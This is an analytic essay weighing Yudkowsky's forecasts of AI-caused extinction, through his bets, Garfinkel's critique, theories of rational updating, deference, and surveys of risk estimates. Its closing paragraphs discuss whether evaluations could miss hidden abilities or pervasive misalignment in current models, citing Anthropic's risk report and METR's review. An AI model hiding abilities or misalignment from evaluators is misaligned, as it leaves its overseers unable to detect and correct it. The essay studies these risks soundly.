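In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. This was surprisingly difficult because both were happy to extend existing trends for the next few years, so they often made the same short-term predictions. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, and objected that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky couldn't claim afterwards that the world had gone as he said.

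Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about how soon AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky put the chance by the end of 2025 at over 16 per cent, and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

We can measure Yudkowsky's win in bits, where one bit means that the winner gave the outcome twice the probability that the loser did:

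log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

If AI had failed, the probabilities to compare would have been 0.84 and 0.92, and Yudkowsky would have lost about 0.13 bits (log₂(0.84 / 0.92) ≈ −0.13). Because AI succeeded, a reader who had trusted the two men equally on questions like this should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. He deserves more credit if his real probability was well above 16 per cent, but he can claim credit only for the figure he committed to in advance.

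One bit is some evidence, but not much. Both men thought a gold medal by 2025 was unlikely, though Yudkowsky's forecast was closer. Christiano had also given AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, and both systems failed to solve the sixth problem that July. The bet was about how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so someone who expected rapid progress and thought AI would be safe could also have won it.

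Caplan and Yudkowsky have a bet on whether AI will end the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, at the start of the bet, because Yudkowsky could not collect the money if the world ended. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out everyone on the Earth's surface by 1 January 2030.

These terms break even at a 50 per cent chance of doom only if we ignore interest. The bet works like a loan that doubles over thirteen years, at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, and that Yudkowsky need not repay if everyone dies. Someone happy to borrow at that rate could accept it without expecting any disaster. Yudkowsky also explained that he was partly joking. Caplan is famous for winning his bets, and Yudkowsky wanted to take advantage of that by having him bet on the world's survival. So if Caplan wins in 2030, it will count against a forecast of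 doom by that date, but it won't show that Yudkowsky ever held one with much confidence.

### Garfinkel's list and the replies

Garfinkel groups his examples under six headings. The first two cover nanotechnology and the early plans for AI, and these forecasts clearly failed. The third is the Hanson debate. The fourth is that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky treated his arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, although they had important gaps. This is a criticism of how well he supported his view. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent at the time, and no event has yet shown whether that was too high.

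The fifth example concerns "coherence arguments". These start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some score. Yudkowsky put an argument of this kind near the start of an introduction to AI risk in 2016. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objects to moving from "this AI is intelligent" to "this AI will act as though it maximises a score" and from there to doom. He has more sympathy for an argument that starts from the fact that people will build AI to achieve things. The example is an argument rather than a forecast, and after reading the comments, Garfinkel thought he might remove it altogether.

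The replies about fairness focus on the oldest cases. One defender compares the nanotechnology forecast to an old essay from school, and lists some silly opinions he held at that age, such as that any nuclear power station was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel answers that very few young people decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to deal with it and spend years working on it. The MIRI colleague agrees that this is unusual but counts it in Yudkowsky's favour, because holding such a belief and doing nothing would be worse.

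Garfinkel has the better argument about whether the case is relevant. Yudkowsky had planned his life around his conclusions about nanotechnology, so his mistake is evidence of how he reasoned then, though weaker evidence of how he reasons now, more than a quarter of a century later. He denies being an alarmist in general. He told Ngo that he was more optimistic than the average person about global warming, and that many people in his circle worried more than he did about biotechnology.

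Garfinkel's last charge is that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken his failed forecasts into account. Yudkowsky's many confessions in the 2008 posts are about why he took so long to see that AI was dangerous. He doesn't ask there why he expected nanotechnology by 2010, or why he thought his team could build an AI so soon. One defender objects that it makes no sense to demand a confession about the Hanson debate or coherence arguments, since Yudkowsky still thinks he was right about them. The objection is correct, so the charge applies only to the forecasts that plainly failed.

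Yudkowsky had no time to check Garfinkel's post before it appeared in June 2022, but he had already answered a similar complaint in December 2021, in an essay written partly as a comic dialogue. A character based on Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, brings up a "certain teenaged futurist" who made predictions about AI. Yudkowsky's character accepts that someone might think this relevant, and quotes the futurist's 1999 estimates of seed AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. He says he dislikes people who get something wrong when young and then argue that nobody else could do better. When another character complains that the young man gave no probabilities, Yudkowsky's character replies that almost nobody gave them in 1999. He adds that the young man had a promising future partly because he let himself be "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed".

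So Yudkowsky has publicly admitted the errors, and Garfinkel's charge is slightly too strong. But most of the reply is about the standards of 1999 and the merits of being clearly wrong. It doesn't explain what led him to such early dates, or what he has changed in his forecasting to avoid a similar mistake about AI.

### Why nobody can score the extinction forecast yet

Yudkowsky's forecast is about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence with present methods. Until someone does, people will survive whether the forecast is right or wrong, so our survival so far isn't evidence against it.

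Some of Garfinkel's readers wondered whether survival could ever count against a forecast of doom, since nobody would be around to notice if it came true. One of them answered with a story about two hostages. Eli is 99 per cent sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50 per cent chance of exploding each minute. Ten minutes pass without an explosion. The chance of surviving that long beside a real bomb is 1 in 1,024, so Eli's odds should fall from 99 to 1 to about 99 to 1,024, a probability of about 9 per cent. The hostages could not have observed an explosion, but their survival is still good evidence that there is no bomb.

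Our survival is evidence against any forecast that said we would probably be dead by now. It is little evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, which is about what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI, because nobody has built it yet.

If people build a superintelligence with present methods and survive, that one case will be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast, but if everyone dies, nobody will be left to confirm it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person had given extinction a probability of 0.99 and another had given it 0.05. The first gave survival a probability of 0.01 and the second gave it 0.95, so survival would favour the second forecast by 95 to 1.

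Yudkowsky's defenders often point out that he took the danger seriously when hardly anyone else did, and that many experts have since come to agree. That agreement doesn't show that his forecasts were accurate. Garfinkel imagines someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people would have raised their estimates, though not to anything like 50 per cent. The forecaster would have drawn attention to a real risk, but the 50 per cent estimate could still have been far too high.

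Events before superintelligence can test parts of the argument, provided both sides say beforehand what they expect. Yudkowsky came close to this in 2016, when he remarked to Caplan about normal life ending within two years of an AI that could pass for human in conversation. But he and Caplan didn't agree on who would run the conversations or how many the AI would have to pass, so people could disagree about whether the two years have started.

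## What a change in stated certainty says about a thinker's confidence

Yudkowsky has put numbers on too few of his forecasts for anyone to measure his calibration, which is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. Readers can also look for overconfidence in how his certainty has changed. Someone who was nearly sure that superintelligence would be safe, and later nearly sure that it would kill everyone, was probably too sure at least once. But Yudkowsky has already disowned the earlier view, so the change is weaker evidence of overconfidence in the later view than it seems.

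### Why a rational credence has no predictable drift

If a person expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident on average, they should be more confident today. Yudkowsky himself teaches this rule in Read the Sequences' *Update Yourself Incrementally*, where he writes that a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

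The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the idea a stronger form in 1984, which he called the reflection principle. If P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ is their credence at some later time, the principle requires that

P₀(A given that P₁(A) = r) = r

Someone who learned only that they would be 70 per cent confident of A next year should be 70 per cent confident of it now. It follows that their confidence today should equal the average of the confidence levels they might have next year, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

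The principle fails when people have reason to distrust their later selves. A person about to take a drug that makes people believe they can fly shouldn't start believing it in advance. The principle also fails when people expect to forget. Someone who knows they ate pasta last night may say a year from now only that they probably did, but that is no reason to be less sure today.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes a person with a phobia of flying who knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They should ignore this when estimating the risk at home. About AI, though, Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present one, because his future self will have seen more of it.

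Carlsmith also points out that the direction of a change can be easy to predict, even though the average change must be zero. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election, and is about to check the newspaper, should be 99 per cent sure that their confidence will soon rise by one point. The 1 per cent chance that it will fall by 99 points balances this exactly.

People can even expect to grow more worried about something they think unlikely. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers start with an 8 per cent chance of dying. There is an 80 per cent chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's pessimism rose for many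 years after 2004, but the fact that it kept rising doesn't by itself show that he was irrational.

However, a rational person should never see more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will rise to x times its present level. If they saw a 60 per cent chance of it doubling, for example, the average of their future credences would be at least 1.2 times their present one.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99 per cent should see at most a 2 per cent chance of ever falling to 50 per cent, since their credence in survival would have to rise from 1 per cent to 50. Such a low chance is hard to justify for someone who has already reversed their view on the subject once. Yudkowsky's earlier reversal counts somewhat less because he was young at the time, but anyone who gives a figure like 99 per cent should check whether they really think they are so unlikely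 to be reassured.

### How far a rational believer's credence should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule about drift into a test that outsiders can use without knowing what evidence a person saw or what they should have concluded from it.

The test compares two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the credence, so it is highest at 0.5 and zero when the person is certain. For a rational believer, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, suppose the credence goes from π to π′ in one step. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is then

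(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The right-hand side averages zero because a rational believer expects π′ to equal π on average.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, an observer's credence that both will land heads is 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to 0 and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the credence rises to 0.5, and the second toss takes it to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

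Now suppose that the young Yudkowsky gave extinction from superintelligence a credence of 0.05, later reached 0.5, and finally reached 0.99. The 0.05 is invented, because he gave no such figure in 1996. The 0.5 is close to what he remembers believing in the early 2010s, and the 0.99 stands for his recent near-certainty. The movement is

0.45² + 0.49² = 0.2025 + 0.2401 = 0.4426

The initial uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A rational believer who started there would average 0.0475 of total movement by the time they learned the truth, and this path has more than nine times that.

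A few rational believers will move much more than average. Movement is never negative, so it can reach 0.4426 in at most 0.0475 / 0.4426 of cases, or about 11 per cent. The start and end of the path alone give a tighter limit. A rational believer who starts at 0.05 reaches 0.99 at most 0.05 / 0.99 of the time, or about 5 per cent.

The figure for movement also depends on how many intermediate credences we record. If Yudkowsky had gone from 0.05 to 0.99 in 94 steps of 0.01, the movement would have been only 0.0094, although a rational believer who started at 0.05 would still reach 0.99 no more than about 5 per cent of the time. Nobody recorded his credence year by year, so the limit based on the start and end is more useful here.

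Even that limit proves little about him, because it depends entirely on the invented starting point. If he had started at 0.3, a rational believer could have reached 0.99 up to 30 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated person who gives many claims a credence of 0.05 will find that one in twenty is true. If extinction is one of those, the evidence should bring them close to certainty.

The selection problem with converts also applies to Yudkowsky, because we study him partly for how much his views changed. If 1,000 rational thinkers each started with 0.05 confidence in a different claim, as many as 50 could reach 0.99, and we would mostly hear about those 50.

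Augenblick and Rabin recommend running their main test on a set of beliefs with a total movement of at least 3. It would take about seven independent paths as dramatic as this one to reach that total. When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20 per cent more movement than a rational group would show on average. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so a record of Yudkowsky's credences on many subjects could show whether he does the same.

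The first half of the invented path is much less likely than the second. A rational believer who starts at 0.05 will reach 0.5 at most 10 per cent of the time, but one who starts at 0.5 can reach 0.99 about half the time. The swing is therefore mainly a reason to think the young Yudkowsky was overconfident, which he already admits.

### One big change or many small ones

Some of Yudkowsky's advice on changing one's mind seems contradictory. In *Update Yourself Incrementally*, he tells readers to adjust their beliefs a little with each piece of evidence. If a theory says that a coin lands heads 95 per cent of the time, an occasional tail doesn't refute it, and its supporters should become slightly less confident and wait for more tosses.

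In his account of 2001 on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky faults himself for conceding too gradually and says it is "far more efficient to admit one huge mistake" than many little ones. He calls the complete rethink he should have made "Halt, Melt, and Catch Fire".

Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock seems to favour changing estimates in small steps. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), which Tetlock co-wrote, examined more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. On average, people in the main sample made two forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 20 percentage points at a time. The "superforecasters", whom the organisers chose from the top 2 per cent each season, made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates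 by 11 points.

However, the people who took small steps mostly had better first estimates, so they had less to correct. The small steps themselves didn't make them accurate, and when the researchers recalculated the forecasts as though everyone had made smaller changes, accuracy got worse. Frequent updating did help. People who updated often started no better than others but improved more. The researchers also warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results.

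Someone whose starting estimate is badly wrong shouldn't imitate superforecasters by changing it slowly. It matters more whether they also revise everything that depends on the changed belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has a 90 per cent chance of ending well if a certain premise is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. A person who is sure of the premise gives the plan a 90 per cent chance. If they concede a 10 per cent chance that the premise is false, they should lower their estimate to (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82 per cent, and if they concede 20 per cent, to 74 per cent. By his own account, Yudkowsky made concessions of this size in 2001 but was still almost as keen to start coding.

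Small changes in confidence work well when weak evidence arrives gradually, but a large change is better when someone receives strong evidence or discovers a mistake in their own reasoning. People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

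Carlsmith describes a mistake that called for a large change in his estimate. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. Together these figures implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92 per cent sure that people would avoid catastrophe (1 − 0.05/0.65). When he noticed this, he realised he would be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He wasn't sure whether new evidence justified the whole increase, but he thought it better to "just say oops" than to stay consistent with a bad estimate.

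By this standard, Yudkowsky was right to make a sudden break around 2002, because he had found a mistake in a premise, though he took too long to do it. His later pessimism grew instead out of years of news about neural networks and his own institute's research. We would expect the pessimism of someone following that news sensibly to rise gradually, though this doesn't show that he stopped at the right probability.

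### What he believes and what he says

A person's private credence, the probability they would bet on, can differ from what they choose to tell a particular audience. Some people also form an all-things-considered estimate, which allows for hidden flaws in their own reasoning and for the opinions of informed people who disagree. Someone might be 99 per cent convinced by an argument, lower this to 85 per cent because able critics reject it (both numbers are invented), and tell a newspaper that disaster is "the most likely result", all without lying or changing their mind.

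Yudkowsky's stark book title, the milder phrases in his essay for TIME and the 99.5 per cent a reporter remembered could all express the same degree of confidence. Plotting them as successive beliefs would show changes of mind that may never have happened. Augenblick and Rabin make a similar point about random errors in reported beliefs, which make people seem to change their beliefs more than they do.

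Silence is just as hard to interpret. The critical essay *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) complained that Yudkowsky had not denied thinking himself the most important person in history, and took his silence as confirmation. A reader then pointed out an earlier post in which he had doubted his abilities, and the critic became much less sure of this. The essay also quotes Yudkowsky's view that people often sound too modest because others punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. If he resists that pressure, the confidence he states may be closer to the confidence he has than is true of most people.

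Yudkowsky explains his distrust of made-up probabilities in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences. He thinks that "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning from data or calculation. When he has neither, he would rather trust instinct, as a baseball player does when catching a ball. He says this is why he usually writes "maybe", "probably" or "surely".

His main example is an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the world. A speaker at a conference put the chance that the safety papers contained an error at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance of disaster if they did at 1 in 1,000 or more. Together these imply a risk of at least 1 in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong, but thought that putting numbers on a shaky argument gave it too much authority.

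Yudkowsky admits that his position on the Large Hadron Collider is inconsistent. A machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only about once.

Words are an imprecise way to express certainty, though. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes Andrew and Michael Mauboussin's survey of 1,700 people, most of whom took a "real possibility" to mean a chance somewhere between about 20 and 80 per cent. It also quotes Tetlock's complaint that forecasters who say something "may" happen can never be wrong.

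The blogger Scott Alexander defends informal percentages in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, partly because they are convenient. He imagines that experts find a fatal flaw in every rocket planned for a trip to Mars but don't build a mathematical model. People who already thought a landing by 2050 was unlikely would then have good reason to think it much less likely, and percentages would let them easily say by how much.

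Yudkowsky's caution about giving numbers is least convincing when he sounds nearly certain. "Everyone dies" could mean odds of 9 to 1 or 999 to 1, so readers can fairly ask which he means.

### Correcting an overconfident source

Suppose a reader decides that Yudkowsky means 99 per cent but suspects he is overconfident. They could ignore the figure and consider only his arguments, but they would lose whatever he knows that they can't judge for themselves. They could also discount the figure by averaging it with another estimate. Giving his 99 per cent a quarter of the weight and someone else's 10 per cent the rest would produce about 32 per cent.

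They could also correct his figure by shrinking its log-odds before combining it with anything else. The log-odds of a credence p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and halving them is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A credence of 99 per cent has odds of 99 to 1, so halving its log-odds gives odds of about 9.95 to 1, or a credence of about 91 per cent.

Halving a person's log-odds corrects the overconfidence that comes from counting every piece of evidence twice, if the person started at even odds. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so each piece of evidence adds to the log-odds. Even odds correspond to log-odds of zero, so someone who starts there and counts everything twice ends up with exactly twice the right log-odds.

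Shrinking the log-odds in this way treats 50 per cent as the starting point, so it can never bring a figure of 99 per cent below 50. A reader who thinks, before looking at the evidence, that claims of this kind have only a 5 per cent chance of being true should shrink towards 5 per cent instead. Moving 99 per cent halfway towards 5 in log-odds gives about 70 per cent, compared with 91 when moving halfway towards 50. The choice of starting point can therefore matter as much as the amount of shrinking.

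To justify halving the log-odds rather than, say, reducing them by a quarter, we would need a long list of Yudkowsky's own probabilities on questions that now have answers, ideally on similar subjects and not chosen for how they turned out. Halving would be right if claims he called 99 per cent likely came true 91 per cent of the time, and his other probabilities were too extreme to the same degree. A short list would not be enough, because someone who is right about such claims 91 per cent of the time still has a 39 per cent chance of being right about ten in a row (0.91¹⁰).

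Even a large set of data may not give a useful correction for an individual. Atanasov and colleagues studied a main sample of 515 forecasters, who had each answered 113 questions on average. They tested the effect of making everyone's changes of estimate up to 30 per cent larger or smaller. The best adjustment improved average scores by only 0.3 per cent. They also found that the usual size of a person's changes predicted the best adjustment for that person too poorly to justify individual corrections. They adjusted the size of changes rather than the confidence of final estimates, but it would be harder still to estimate a personal correction for Yudkowsky from a handful of scored forecasts.

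Any factor for him is therefore a guess, so it is safer to try several. If a reader keeps three-quarters of the log-odds, 99 per cent becomes 97. If they keep half, it becomes 91, and if they keep a quarter, it becomes 76. A reader who would make the same decision at 76 per cent as at 97 doesn't need to choose between the factors.

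## How much weight to give Yudkowsky's present estimate

After correcting Yudkowsky's near-certainty for overconfidence, a reader still has to decide how much weight to give his estimate relative to other people's. This is a question about deference, which means moving your credence towards someone else's because they hold it. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference. He has published his arguments at length and often warned against relying too much on other people's authority, as Garfinkel acknowledges in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. But few people can check every step of those arguments, so most will defer to somebody.

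### Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah on deference

Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's estimate deserves no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has studied AI risk for a long time. He accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject more than anyone and developed many of the first arguments about it, but he thinks Yudkowsky's failed and overconfident forecasts at least cancel out these advantages. Garfinkel later admitted that he had done little to show this, and that readers could fairly call his main claim under-supported.

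He makes a better case for separating originality from accuracy. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Yudkowsky has shown this too, but more than twenty years ago.

Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that many people have clean records only because they never made a big claim. He also worried that a researcher who states an all-things-considered estimate will look better calibrated than one who reports where their own arguments lead. If we reward the first kind, we end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others. Ngo would adjust for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give real weight to his worldview, meaning his whole set of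 connected beliefs about what matters and what to do. In 2022, Ngo gave that worldview a credence of 15 or 20 per cent.

Rohin Shah thought this suited researchers looking for ideas better than people with money to spend. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it matters in half of them, so the same project is worth 5,000 times as much. Shah had heard the 99.99 per cent figure second-hand, and others in the discussion doubted that it was Yudkowsky's considered view. One guessed about 95 per cent, at which the project would still be worth a tenth of what it is worth at 50 per cent.

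### Ngo's arithmetic

Ngo tried to show that these gaps shrink when people defer only in part. He borrowed Shah's example of an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, and assumed that its value depended on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few claims behind his research. He supposed that Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of being right was 90 per cent and his own was 10 per cent. Someone who trusted only Yudkowsky would then value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who trusted only Ngo.

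But hardly anyone has to choose between those two extremes. One realistic option is to treat Yudkowsky like a typical AI safety researcher, which on Ngo's figures gives about 0.1. The other is to halve Yudkowsky's 90 per cent, give the result 30 per cent of the weight, and leave the other 70 per cent with everyone else:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organisation is then worth about twice as much, which Ngo considered a small difference.

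This sum assumes that every other researcher shares Ngo's 10 per cent and that 30 per cent, the figure in dispute, is the right weight. It also assumes that halving a probability is a good way to correct overconfidence. Halving the log-odds instead turns 90 per cent into 75 and raises the total to 0.295. Finally, it assumes that everyone agrees on how much the research would achieve if Yudkowsky is right. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would expect a thousand times more from his own work than from the rest of the field's, in which case the two sides disagree about how much the research would achieve as well as how likely he is to be right. Shah added that on this reasoning no charitable project could ever look more than about ten times better than another, though many plainly are.

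Whether a factor of two matters depends on the alternatives. If the next best use of the money is worth 0.15 on the same scale, the higher estimate changes the decision, but at 0.5 both estimates lead to the same choice.

Partial deference shrinks the gap in Shah's pandemic example. If we treat 0.1 and 0.205 as chances of extinction from AI, the chance of survival falls from 0.9 to 0.795, and preventing pandemics loses about 12 per cent of its value. The enormous gaps appear only for readers who adopt Yudkowsky's figure outright. Shah is right to warn about these readers, and Garfinkel was writing largely for them.

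Ngo later proposed a different method: work out what plan follows from each worldview, then divide money and effort among the plans. Shah thought this reasonable but pointed out that cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources, so people would still have to argue about the weights.

### What makes someone a peer

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In a well-known example by David Christensen, two usually reliable friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Conciliationists say that each friend should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Defenders of steadfastness, such as Thomas Kelly in his early work, say that a friend who did the sum correctly may keep their answer.

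Steadfastness is little help to most readers of Yudkowsky, because it applies only to people who have worked through the arguments and reached their own answer. A newcomer is not a peer of Yudkowsky or of his expert critics. When experts disagree and the newcomer can't tell who has reasoned better, some kind of conciliation between their views is the sensible default.

It isn't obvious how to combine experts' estimates, though. If one expert says 99 per cent and another says 10, the plain average is about 55 per cent, but averaging their log-odds gives about 77. The second method gives more weight to estimates near 0 or 100 per cent, so experts who exaggerate their certainty have more influence on the result. A reader who suspects overconfidence should prefer the plain average, or correct the estimates before combining them.

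We also need a way to decide who counts as a peer without assuming an answer to the disputed question. Otherwise each side could dismiss the other for being wrong about AI. Adam Elga has pointed out how hard this is in real controversies, where people who disagree about one question usually disagree about related questions too. Yudkowsky and his critics differ over how suddenly AI will improve, what training does to a network's goals and whether current alignment research is useful, so they agree on very little that could be used to judge who is a peer.

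Garfinkel was right to bring in Yudkowsky's past forecasts, which are one of the few neutral tests available. Yudkowsky's record since his early twenties is too short and mixed to place him clearly above or below other serious researchers. That favours giving his estimate of the probability of extinction about as much weight as theirs, even if he noticed the question long before they did.

### What other people estimate

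Other people's estimates are mostly much lower than Yudkowsky's, but they are answers to several different questions. In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent for the chance that, before 2100, humans go extinct or are permanently disempowered, meaning that they survive but lose control of their future for good. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent, and nine people said 70 or more. One respondent put extinction alone below 10 per cent.

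A similar distinction applies to the estimate of Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research. He wrote in 2026 that he saw about a 35 per cent chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a one in four chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 9 per cent chance of a takeover in that period that leads to extinction.

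AI researchers in general are less worried than Yudkowsky. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey gives a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of extinction or something similar, and 10 per cent for one version of the question. The survey is three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that such speculation distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, but that complaint has no bearing on whether 5 per cent is too high.

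Forecasters disagree even more. An earlier tournament asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from just under one in a million to 37 per cent.

| Who | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar | Median 5 per cent, or 10 on one wording |
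| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25 per cent |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | 35 per cent |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10 to 20 per cent |
| Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing the 2025 book | Extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI | 2.6 per cent |
| Soares, October 2026 | No people left within ten years | Over 50 per cent |
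| Yudkowsky, as a reporter recalled in 2025 | AI kills the reporter | 99.5 per cent |

None of these figures answers quite the conditional question in the book's title. The lowest estimate in the table shows how much this matters. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reached it in five steps. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training makes it safe, and a 70 per cent chance that better methods succeed if ordinary training doesn't. He then gave a 60 per cent chance that a near miss leads people to shut dangerous systems down, and a 20 per cent chance that the AI couldn't defeat us anyway:

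0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

The book's claim applies only if someone has built the machine without better methods and without stopping after a near miss. That leaves two of the five steps, and if their figures stay the same, the risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent. Much of the apparent gap between him and Yudkowsky is therefore a disagreement about whether people will act sensibly before it is too late.

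Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objects to multiplying stages like this. He argues that people tend to choose a middling probability for each stage, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. They also forget other routes to the same outcome, and when one safeguard fails, they don't adjust their estimate for the next one enough. Multiplying can also make extinction look likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 sounds cautious, and ends up with a 63 per cent chance of extinction.

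Harms is as pessimistic as the book's authors, but he thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic from reading the book is making a mistake. No single book on a wild and controversial topic should leave anyone extremely confident. He says the authors' confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find any. Readers can't examine most of that experience, so they have to take it partly on trust.

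### Counting the same argument many times

Many people who worry about AI learned the argument from Yudkowsky, or from someone who had learned it from him. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately. Suppose ten researchers all expect disaster, and each opinion alone would justify multiplying the odds of disaster by 1.5. Ten independent opinions would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise a reader's credence from 10 per cent to 87 per cent. If nine of the researchers trusted the tenth, there is only one independent opinion, and the credence should rise only to 14 per cent.

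In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, one reader cited Soares as a second very capable person who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism. Another replied that it would have been hard to become head of MIRI without sharing it. Soares's agreement is still some evidence, because he studied the problem for years and could have found a flaw. But it is weaker evidence than an independent expert's agreement, because he probably would not have been head of MIRI if he had found a flaw.

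Ngo considers it strong evidence in Yudkowsky's favour that the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, moved towards his views over a decade. The strength of that evidence depends on how many members checked the arguments. Garfinkel noticed that the "death with dignity" post alarmed people although it contained few new arguments, which he took as a sign that they were deferring to Yudkowsky. A MIRI colleague answered that Yudkowsky had already published hundreds of thousands of words of reasons, but some of the alarmed readers may not have read them. Sceptics copy one another too, and a researcher who dismisses the danger because everyone else in the laboratory does adds no independent evidence.

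People also choose their field partly because of what they believe. If, to use invented numbers, 1,000 people hear the argument, 100 might put the risk at 50 per cent and 900 at 2 per cent, for an average of 6.8 per cent. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second then go to work on AI safety, the average inside the field is about 40 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. This kind of selection probably raised the summit's median of 25 per cent. Few attendees came close to Yudkowsky's figure, which is more striking because they were already more worried than most people.

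### When evidence can replace testimony

Public evidence reduces the need for testimony, just as published arguments do. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a *Risk Report* arguing that its current models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The report divides this argument into claims that outsiders can challenge one at a time. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

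The evaluation group METR reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

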